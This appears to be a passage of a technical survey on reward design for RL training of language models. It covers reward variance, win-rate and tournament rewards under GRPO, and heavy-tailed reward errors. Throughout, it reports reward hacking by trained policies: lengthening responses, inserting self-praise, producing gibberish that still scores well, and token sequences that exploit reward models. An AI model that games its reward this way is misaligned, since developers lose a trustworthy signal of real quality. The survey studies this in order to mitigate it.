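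The most surprising result was that, in the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised true quality faster than training directly on ArmoRM, the measure of true quality itself. All five trained reward models had more reward variance than ArmoRM, which fits the theory. The advantage was temporary. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The value of a wide spread of rewards therefore depends partly on how long a developer intends to train.

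### Public reward models and six policies

Razin and colleagues extended their comparison of four public reward models to six policies. Four were base models they had fine-tuned themselves, and the two marked "Instruct" were already tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the gain in true quality under RLOO.

| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
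| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 |

The pattern described earlier for Pythia-1B held for all six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in the training score, but it never produced the best policy, and for four of the six it produced the worst. The likely cause is its lower accuracy. It ranked 64% to 68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, while the other three reward models ranked 70% to 76% correctly.

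The best reward model varies by policy, as the theory predicts, but some of the differences between reward models are too small to count as evidence. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four results lie within the variation between repeated runs. The clearest contrast is between Llama-3.2-1B, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B did best, and Pythia-2.8B, where GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did best.

Reward variance also depended heavily on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had a variance of 0.64 on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 on the Instruct version of the same model. Gains in true quality were also smaller for the Instruct models, but this may be because those models had less room to improve.

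### Spread counts only as far as it follows quality

A formula that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use for their predictions helps to explain these results. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Early in training without GRPO's division, the average of any property f of the responses changes by approximately

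η × Cov(f, r)

where η grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. Cov(f, r) is the covariance within a prompt, which is positive when responses with more of the property tend to earn higher rewards.

If the property is the reward itself, the covariance is simply the reward variance. The correlation of 0.98 between reward variance and the gain in training score is therefore close to what the arithmetic leads one to expect, and is weak evidence that variance improves a policy. If the property is true quality q, the change is approximately

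η × corr(q, r) × std(q) × std(r)

For a given policy, the choice of reward model does not change std(q). It affects only how closely the reward follows quality, corr(q, r), and how widely the reward varies, std(r). These two factors are multiplied together, which would explain why a combination of accuracy and variance predicted true gains better than variance alone. A reward with no correlation to quality yields no expected improvement, however widely it varies, and a reward with a negative correlation does more damage as its spread increases.

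Wang and colleagues tested whether covariance could predict how changes to a reward model affect response quality during training. They altered a reward model in eight ways, for example by making it value headings or lists more or less, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with each version from six starting points. Before training, they calculated how each alteration covaried with quality, as judged by two stronger reward models. They excluded two alterations from the analysis because these made the responses grow until many hit the length limit. For the other six, the predicted ranking by effect on quality had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30.

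Wang and colleagues also predicted the gap between the training score and true quality, a measure of reward hacking, but this forecast did not last. The rank correlation fell from 0.94 early on to −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The altered reward models differed in spread by a factor of up to 1.56, so the researchers repeated the test with equal initial spreads, and the ranking still reversed. Further analysis linked the reversal to how far the policy had moved from its starting point. When the researchers tested three better reward models instead of altered ones, the forecast order still held at step 200.

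Reward variance measured before training has the same limitation, since it describes only the starting policy's responses. Wang and colleagues recommend recalculating the covariance at a later checkpoint. Developers can do this only if they have a trusted measure of quality for a sample of responses.

An experiment by Shang and colleagues illustrates how additional variance can move a policy in an unhelpful direction. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each had two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a full point only if the response satisfied both.

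Suppose the policy initially satisfies one constraint half of the time and the other 1% of the time, independently. The half-point reward then has a variance of about 0.065 and the all-or-nothing reward about 0.005. Almost all the extra variance comes from the easy constraint. In the experiments, when one constraint was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some other cases with very unequal constraints, however, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

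### What GRPO changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes std(r) from the formula for the gain in quality. The formula becomes η × corr(q, r) × std(q), so a wider spread of rewards no longer helps at the start of training. Wang and colleagues made this adjustment to their forecast when they repeated the test with GRPO, and the adjusted forecast predicted early changes slightly better than the unadjusted one.

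Razin and colleagues also used GRPO to repeat their comparison of public reward models, for the three policies of about 1 billion parameters. With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores are. RM-Gemma-2B still produced the largest gains in training score for all three policies (0.48, 1.03 and 0.50). The size of its score differences cannot have made the updates stronger. A more likely reason is that its scores lie further apart, so a policy's average score rises by more points when it shifts towards higher-scoring responses.

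A wider spread of rewards did not lead to larger gains in true quality. On Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, produced the largest gain, 0.131, compared with 0.080 for RM-Gemma-2B. On the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the four gains ranged only from 0.274 to 0.290, and on the Instruct version from 0.139 to 0.159. These runs are weaker evidence than the RLOO runs that the best reward model depends on the policy.

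In an appendix, *MMR1* argues that higher reward variance still guarantees larger improvements under GRPO if constants are rescaled. However, the rescaling factor is the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which differs between prompts and offsets the advantage of high-variance prompts. The argument supports the weaker claim that GRPO can make progress whenever the rewards in a group differ.

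Low reward variance is still a problem under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards enlarges random errors along with real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models trained as agents, derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, all else being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when reward-model scores were noisy.

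A developer who uses RLOO could widen the spread by multiplying all the scores, but in preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this did not change the trends they had observed. They suggest that when the true gradient is tiny, noise may dominate its estimate, and multiplication enlarges the noise along with the gradient. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a more elaborate adjustment of a reward model's scores to raise their variance. An adjustment that uses only the existing scores can change how strongly training favors one response over another, but it cannot add information about which response is better. Razin and colleagues suggest training the reward model to leave larger margins between preferred and rejected responses, though they regard the best way to increase variance as an open question.

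## The view that only comparisons between responses should count

A developer can ask a judge only which of two responses is better, instead of using its scores and widening the gaps between them. Supporters argue that judges rank texts more reliably than they score them, so the reward should depend only on the ranking.

### The case against absolute scores

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniCreative* that a score of 8 out of 10 for a story is ambiguous without a reference. A judge might give an 8 to a competent story in one call and to an excellent one in the next. The judge doesn't need a consistent standard for an 8 to choose the better of two stories.

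Judges also give good texts similar scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *ArenaRL* that a policy's responses become more alike as it improves, and that a judge then scores them within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In their example, repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as scores for different responses.

Some evidence suggests that comparing responses is easier than grading them. The judges in *Long-form RewardBench* did much better when they chose among four responses than when they scored each one separately. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models wrote several stories for a prompt and picked the best through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to an ordinary one more than half of the time, and the margin grew with the number of stories. A small model can therefore pick out stories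 that are better than the ones it usually writes. The models did not also grade the stories one at a time, so the test doesn't show that comparison was easier.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

The most direct method compares every pair of responses in a group. A response's reward is its win rate:

w_i = (number of responses that i beats) / (G − 1)

Comparing every pair in a group of 8 responses takes 28 comparisons. Motwani and colleagues calculate a separate win rate for each rubric criterion and take their weighted average.

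Comparing every response with a single reference takes less computation. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws the reference at random from the group, so the reference improves along with the policy. The judge writes criteria for the request, critiques both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. Only the order of the scores affects the advantage, which is 1 if the response beats the reference and −1 otherwise.

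If the reference is the best or worst response, the results don't show how the others compare. Jia and colleagues therefore discard groups with lopsided results, keeping a group of 16 only if between 4 and 12 responses beat the reference. With a perfectly consistent judge, this rule would discard roughly four groups in ten.

Wei and colleagues instead draw a new opponent for each response and give 2 points for a win and −2 for a loss. The expected reward is 4w_i − 2, so a single comparison gives a noisy estimate of the win rate.

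A judge can also order the whole group. In listwise judging it sees all the responses at once, but Jia and colleagues chose pairs because extra responses may distract the judge. Zhang and colleagues build the ranking from pairwise matches and convert it into rewards:

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (G − 1)

The best response has rank 0. GRPO then standardizes these rewards as usual.

Zhang and colleagues use a seeded knockout tournament to avoid comparing every pair. The policy writes one response by always choosing the most probable next token, and the judge compares every other response with it to produce a provisional ranking, or seeding. The highest seed then meets the lowest, the second highest meets the second lowest, and so on, so that strong responses are unlikely to eliminate each other early. Responses are ranked by the round they reach, with ties broken by their average match scores.

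They tested five formats on travel planning with groups of 8. The win rates below are against reference answers from stronger models. The policy's win rate before reinforcement learning was 16.4%.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents have equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
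| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament nearly matched the full set of comparisons with half the computation. The test set had 250 tasks, so each figure has a sampling error of around 3 percentage points, and the order of the formats is uncertain.

### Four stories, one ranking

Suppose that one story in a group is excellent and the other three are almost equally mediocre. A judge that measured quality perfectly and a judge that only ranked the stories would produce different training signals under GRPO:

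| Story | True quality | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.51 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.64 | 0 | −1.34 |

The ranking makes story B more likely, although B is well below the group's average quality. It also pushes D down about twice as hard as the scores do, because D scored 0.02 lower than B. If all four stories were equally good and the judge still had to rank them, they would get the same four advantages in an arbitrary order.

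This happens because a complete ranking fixes both the mean and the spread of the rewards. Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average win rate is always ½. The variance is

(G + 1) / (12(G − 1))

which gives a standard deviation of 0.37 for four responses and 0.31 for sixteen, whatever the real gaps in quality. In the terms of Viswanathan and colleagues, a judge that must always name a winner has a specificity of zero, since it never gives two equally good responses the same reward.

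Two remedies are to allow ties and to average over several criteria. If story B wins on plot and story C wins on dialogue, averaging brings their rewards closer together, which recovers some information about how close the stories are. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a response should receive 0 or −1 when repeated votes disagree.

### A mean that cannot rise

When the reward is a win rate, its mean stays at ½ for every policy, which Motwani and colleagues see as an advantage. An absolute score gives the policy a fixed target, and the policy can raise its average score without writing better. In their experiment with absolute rubric scores, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve.

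A fixed mean prevents scores from crowding at the top of the scale, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking. GRPO already subtracts the group's mean, so a rising mean never rewarded the policy directly. If a judge prefers longer stories, longer stories win in every group and the policy's stories get longer, while the average win rate remains ½. Developers also lose a warning sign, because the reward curve stays flat whether the writing gets better or worse.

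Motwani and colleagues' own analysis allows for this failure. They prove that a small training step on win rates changes expected quality by approximately

(β/2) × μ × ν

where β sets the size of the step, μ is the average difference in true quality between two responses, and ν measures how much better than chance the judge ranks them, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If the judge is right about 70% of pairs of every kind, ν is 0.2. If it favors the worse response, ν is negative and quality falls. Real differences in quality therefore still matter. As the policy's responses become equally good, μ shrinks and progress slows, even though the win rates keep their full spread.

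### Evidence from trained writers

Much of the evidence comes from companies' own research. Alibaba teams produced *Writing-Zero* and *ArenaRL*, and Baidu researchers contributed to *UniCreative*.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base with random-reference comparisons and, separately, with GRPO on scores from a conventional reward model. On 211 in-house prompts, an evaluation model trained on human judgments scored the original model at 1.23, the score-trained model at 2.83 and the comparison-trained model at 3.84. The score-trained model had begun to produce gibberish, yet it did better on WritingBench, a public benchmark of 1,000 writing tasks (8.87 against 8.29). Its responses were 45% longer, and the passages in which it justified or praised its own work were about seven times as long.

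The pairwise judge ranked 57.5% of pairs correctly on a test of Chinese creative writing, compared with 64.7% for the conventional reward model. The model trained with the pairwise judge still wrote better, but the two runs also differed in other ways. The pairwise judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding and was trained on a smaller, filtered set of preferences, and only its run discarded lopsided groups.

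The advantage was also smaller when both runs started from a model already fine-tuned for writing (3.93 against 3.69). In a human evaluation of 166 cases, the comparison-trained version tied 120, won 28 and lost 18, a margin that could easily arise by chance.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, another Alibaba team (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of reward to train a 72-billion-parameter storytelling model. On 300 prompts, human readers preferred its stories 66.8% of the time and those of a model trained with a conventional reward model 20.9% of the time. Here the pairwise judge was much more accurate than the conventional reward model, agreeing with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of pairs compared with 54.1%. So the gain could come from better judgments as much as from the use of comparisons.

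Zhang and colleagues compared absolute scores with tournament ranking, using the same judge model and rubric for both. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 10,000 writing examples, after which it averaged 72.2 across three writing benchmarks. GRPO with absolute scores raised the average to 73.6, and tournament ranking raised it to 80.3. Some of tournament ranking's advantage may come from showing the judge the policy's reasoning as well as the final answer, since the judge saw only the final answer when it gave absolute scores.

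*UniCreative* raised the WritingBench scores of three Qwen3 models, from 63.1 to 73.7 for the smallest and from 77.1 to 82.4 for the largest. Wei and colleagues did not report a comparison run that used absolute scores. Their reward also subtracts up to 5 points for unsuitable length, and 5 points for planning a short text or failing to plan a long one. A winning response with the wrong structure earns 2 − 5 = −3, less than the −2 that a losing response with the right structure earns. The improvement may therefore come as much from the penalties as from the comparisons.

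The cleanest test is by Motwani and colleagues, who varied the type of reward independently of how they introduced the rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B to write stories of up to 1,024 tokens, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Some runs used all 13 criteria from the start. Others followed a curriculum that added one criterion every 100 steps and gave half of the total weight to the newest criterion. The table shows win rates against the starting model on two fiction benchmarks, judged by GPT-5.2.

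| Reward | Criteria | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | All at once | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Win rates | All at once | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Absolute scores | Curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Win rates | Curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Switching from scores to comparisons raised win rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on FictionBench and by 7 to 8 on the other benchmark. The curriculum contributed much less. Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, but they did not compare the full method's stories with those of a model trained on absolute scores.

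The benefit of comparing responses depends on the task. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, the curriculum improved results by 13.4% with absolute scores and by 14.6% with win rates. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge doesn't need a second response to reliably grade criteria such as "lists all side effects", but does need one to grade the quality of a plot.

### Cost and inconsistent judges

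Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when groups are large. A group of 16 stories requires 120 comparisons. If each story has 3,000 words, the judge reads 720,000 words for one prompt, compared with 48,000 if it scores each story once. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the reading, and judging each criterion separately multiplies it by the number of criteria.

A seeded tournament needs only 30 comparisons for 16 responses, and larger groups may be worth using. In Zhang and colleagues' travel tests, increasing the group size from 8 to 16 raised the win rate from 32.5% to 41.8%.

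Judges can also favor a response because of its position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time when Jia and colleagues collected training data from it. Their own judge initially favored the second response, but further training brought the average close to 50%. Zhang and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and add the scores. Wei and colleagues randomly swap the order when training their judge.

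Swapping does not help if a judge's preferences are intransitive, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In a group of three, each story then has a win rate of 0.5, so the policy learns nothing. If all three also beat a fourth story, D, the win rates are 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, so training only makes D less likely. In a knockout tournament, the pairings determine which of the three comes first, and the rewards do not reveal the inconsistency.

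### When rewards depend on the group

Subtracting the group's mean is normally harmless because one response does not affect the rewards of the others. Win rates break this condition, since a story that wins a comparison lowers its opponent's reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that this changes what GRPO optimizes. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected update favors responses according to

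(own expected reward) + α × (expected total reward of the others), where α = −1/(G − 1)

α would have to be +1 to raise the group's average reward. The negative sign means GRPO trains the model to write responses that score higher than the rest of their group.

This does little harm when the rewards are pure win rates. The group's total reward is constant, so whatever one response gains the others lose, and the only effect is that GRPO's update is G/(G − 1) times as large. Gao and colleagues' corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the group's average reward. With pure win rates that average cannot change, so every response would get an advantage of zero.

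The objection is stronger in two other situations. When win rates are added to another reward, such as a length penalty, GRPO gives the comparisons extra weight, 20% more in a group of six. Gao and colleagues also prove that, with more than two responses per group, such updates are in general not the gradient of any single objective. If the judge prefers style A to B, B to C, and C to A, the policy may therefore keep changing its style without settling on a best one.

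GRPO also weakens rewards for variety. A bonus for differing from the other responses has no effect in groups of two and keeps only 3/7 of its intended weight in groups of eight. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a reward that multiplied quality by a bonus for variety. Before training, ten responses to an open-ended prompt contained 4.33 distinct answers on average. With groups of eight, GRPO reduced this to 3.51, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.55 with slightly lower quality per answer (8.70 against 9.07). They did not test win-rate rewards for writing.

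## The view that the highest and lowest scores matter most

A complete ranking gives the best story in a group the same reward no matter how much better it is than the next one. Scores can preserve that difference, and some researchers argue that the highest and lowest scores matter most. Training moves the policy towards its highest-scoring responses, so the policy also learns from any errors in those scores. One very low score can change the advantage of every other response in the group.

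### How far the best response stands out

Suppose the rewards for one prompt follow a normal distribution. The expected highest reward among N responses then lies this many standard deviations above the mean:

∫ x × N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The formula weights each x by the chance that one response scores x and the other N − 1 score lower.

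| Responses | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 2.34 |

Larger groups therefore tend to include rarer, better examples, though with diminishing returns. The gain also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the rewards followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the best of 8 would lie 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 32 would lie 3.1 above.

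The highest score usually overstates quality, because a response can rank first due to a scoring error in its favor. If reward and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 8 responses is on average only 0.71 standard deviations above the mean in quality, half as far above the mean as its score.

### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much such errors cost. Their starting point is the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength β. It gives a response y a probability proportional to

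π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Because of the exponential, a weak penalty concentrates the policy on the top scores. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of the starting policy's.

The theorem assumes that true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward puts responses in the wrong order without changing the overall distribution of scores. The KL divergence is then the same for every such reward. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

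∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The table evaluates this formula for four rewards at four distances from the starting policy. The distances are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

| Reward | 0.15 nats | 0.65 nats | 1.3 nats | 2.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 66% | 81% | 90% | 98% |
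| Top 10% in reverse order | 66% | 80% | 89% | 92% |
| Top half in reverse order | 60% | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Bottom 90% in reverse order | 45% | 49% | 64% | 97% |

Training on a reward that reverses the top half raises the win rate at first, but the win rate then falls back towards 50%. If the reward reverses the bottom 90% instead, the policy gets slightly worse early on and becomes nearly perfect later. Errors at the top therefore matter most when training moves the policy a long way, but in a short run errors in the middle matter too. Reversing only the top tenth does little harm at any of these distances.

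The theorem also describes only the final policy, not the training that produces it. As the generic-story example from Shang and colleagues showed, scoring excellent responses accurately helps little if the policy almost never writes one.

### Rubrics that separate excellent from good

A rubric can give the same score to a good response and an excellent one, because both satisfy every item. Zhang and colleagues address this by showing a language model two strong responses and the current rubric. The model identifies how the responses differ and adds or refines criteria to capture the difference. In the iterative version of the method, the two responses from a pool that score highest under the updated rubric become the next pair.

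In one medical example, two strong responses tied. The model then added a criterion requiring the response to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two did. When the model compared weaker responses, it more often made basic changes, such as adding penalties for obvious mistakes.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini to apply them. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool contained 16 responses per prompt from a wider set of strong models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B (high) and from the untrained policy (low).

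| Rubric | General win rate | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Accuracy, high | Accuracy, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
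| Refined with 4 great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the clearest because only example quality differs. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on strong responses and slightly less accurate on weak ones, yet it produced a better policy in all three columns. On a second set of general prompts, however, the gain was only 0.3 percentage points. The rubrics with four pairs were refined for more rounds, and no run used four good pairs, so some of their advantage may come from the extra rounds.

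Accuracy on strong responses stayed below 50% because the test counted ties as errors. The improvement may therefore come from fewer ties as much as from fewer reversed rankings. The final step lowered this accuracy from 49.2% to 47.9% while the win rates rose, so accuracy on strong responses does not explain all the gains.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, a deliberate choice to remove any mismatch between the two. The health result is supported by HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, where the score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the final one. Refined rubrics also delayed reward hacking in longer runs. None of the experiments involved fiction, where it may be harder to write yes-or-no criteria that separate an excellent story from a good one.

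### When the highest scores are errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and study the case where the error is occasionally enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. The paper proves that the penalty can fail to do this when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

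The proof constructs a policy that produces extreme rewards slightly more often. For example, suppose the starting policy earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy earns such a reward with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before, which raises the average reward by more than 10. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × log(10t²)

The KL divergence is about 1.1 nats when t is 100, 0.02 when t is 10,000 and 0.0003 when t is a million. The policy can therefore gain the same amount of reward with almost no divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats however large t was.

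The extreme responses may not be good. If true quality has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy has almost the same average quality, even when it earns an arbitrarily high reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

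The negative result requires the reward to have a heavy upper tail, which a judge's score between 0 and 1 cannot have. The proof also shows only that a harmful policy exists, not that training would find it. In the example with t at 10,000, the starting policy produces an extreme response once in 10¹² attempts, so ordinary sampling would almost never find one directly. The policy would have to reach one through intermediate responses with rising rewards.

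Scores from real reward models mostly appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, but it was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random tokens had light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

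Reward hacking also occurs with rewards that seem to have light tails, so light tails are not enough to make a reward safe. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. In one of their counterexamples, only responses of medium quality have errors, and these errors are normally distributed. Selecting for ever higher scores then returns average quality to its starting level. For a writing model, the equivalent would be a reward that sometimes greatly overrates formulaic stories but scores excellent ones correctly.

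In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of all responses unchanged. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty. Quality, as scored by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept rising. Since the reward was as accurate as before, the spacing of the scores must have caused the collapse. Replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily, largely prevented the collapse.

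The same research shows how heavy tails can arise without such a transformation. A policy searched for token sequences that exploited a reward model, and under a KL penalty the rewards developed a pronounced upper tail. The setup was artificial because the reward model received raw token numbers without the prompt, but the result shows that normal-looking scores on ordinary text do not rule out extreme scores on other token sequences.

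### One failed response in a group

A very low score can distort a group even when it is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use a group with six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 to illustrate ties. Suppose these are eight stories, and the last one hit the length limit before its ending or repeated the same paragraph until it stopped. GRPO gives them these advantages:

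| Group | Stories scoring 0.8 | Story scoring 0.6 | Story scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight stories | 0.47 | −0.28 | −2.56 |
| Without the failed story | 0.41 | −2.45 | – |

The failed story lowers the mean from 0.77 to 0.675 and raises the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.26. As a result, training hardly discourages the weakest complete story. If that story had scored 0.7, its advantage would have been slightly positive, at 0.05, although every other complete story was better.

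Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that as one reward in a group of G responses moves away from the others, the size of its advantage approaches √(G − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight. This limit keeps the outlier from producing an unlimited update. But the advantages of all the other responses approach the same small value with the opposite sign, so the information about their relative quality is lost.

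Removing the failure creates another problem. Because six of the seven remaining scores tie, GRPO gives the 0.6 story an advantage of −2.45, the lowest possible in a group of seven, and would give it the same advantage if it had scored 0.79. Under RLOO, the gap between the advantages of the 0.8 and 0.6 stories is about 0.23 with or without the failure. The failure shifts the mean under both methods, but the loss of contrast therefore comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

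Long-form training is especially prone to this problem because long texts have more chances to exceed the length limit or become repetitive. A judge that deducts points for every flaw can also produce very low scores. Early in training, a strong push against unfinished stories may be appropriate. Later, when only an occasional story fails, a group containing a failure mostly trains the policy to avoid that failure, rather than to prefer slightly better stories over good ones.

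The distortion is reversed when most of a group fails. If one story is complete and the other seven score 0, the complete story receives an advantage of 2.65 whether it scored 0.9 or 0.3. *TRiMS* (2026) describes this effect in reasoning tasks, where strict length limits left few successful responses and made training unstable. It addresses the problem by using a batch-wide standard deviation, as *C-GRPO* does.

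### What clipping and bounding change

The simplest protection is a floor on the scores. If every score below 0.5 counts as 0.5, the failed story in the example gets −2.14, and the 0.6 story gets −1.24 instead of −0.28. But if a weak policy's stories all score between 0.1 and 0.4, the same floor would give them all the same score. A bound helps only if it is close to the usual range of scores, and that range changes during training.

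*MC-GRPO* (2026) instead subtracts the group's median, which one outlier barely affects, and measures spread as the median distance from that median. In the example, the median is 0.8 and the median distance is zero, so the method needs a minimum value for the spread when many scores tie.

Li and colleagues combine a robust estimate of the group's center with a smooth limit on how far any score can lie from it. When they shifted single rewards by a large amount in saved groups of 16, the standard formula preserved 3.5% of the contrast between the other responses, and their method preserved 52%. They also trained two models to summarize long government reports. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 0.309 to 0.333 for one model and from 0.552 to 0.553 for the other. These were single runs, and the method also changed how the update weights each response, so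 it is unclear how much the treatment of rewards contributed to the gains.

At the upper end, the aim is to stop the policy from optimizing for scores that no longer reflect quality. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response that is already good enough. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the raw rewards multiply the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, whereas the transformed rewards multiply it by 1.01. The transformation flattens only high scores and is almost linear far below the reference, so a failed story can still receive an extremely low score.

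Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref), which flattens both ends. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and measured its win rate against the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
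| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits rose along with the policy's rewards. A fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking in a separate test. The results provide little evidence about GRPO, where Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect. They attribute much of the benefit under PPO to more stable training of PPO's extra network, which GRPO lacks. The sigmoid also did little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main advantage was keeping the policy good for longer, which made it easier to decide when to stop training. The training data contained only prompts and responses shorter than 512 tokens.

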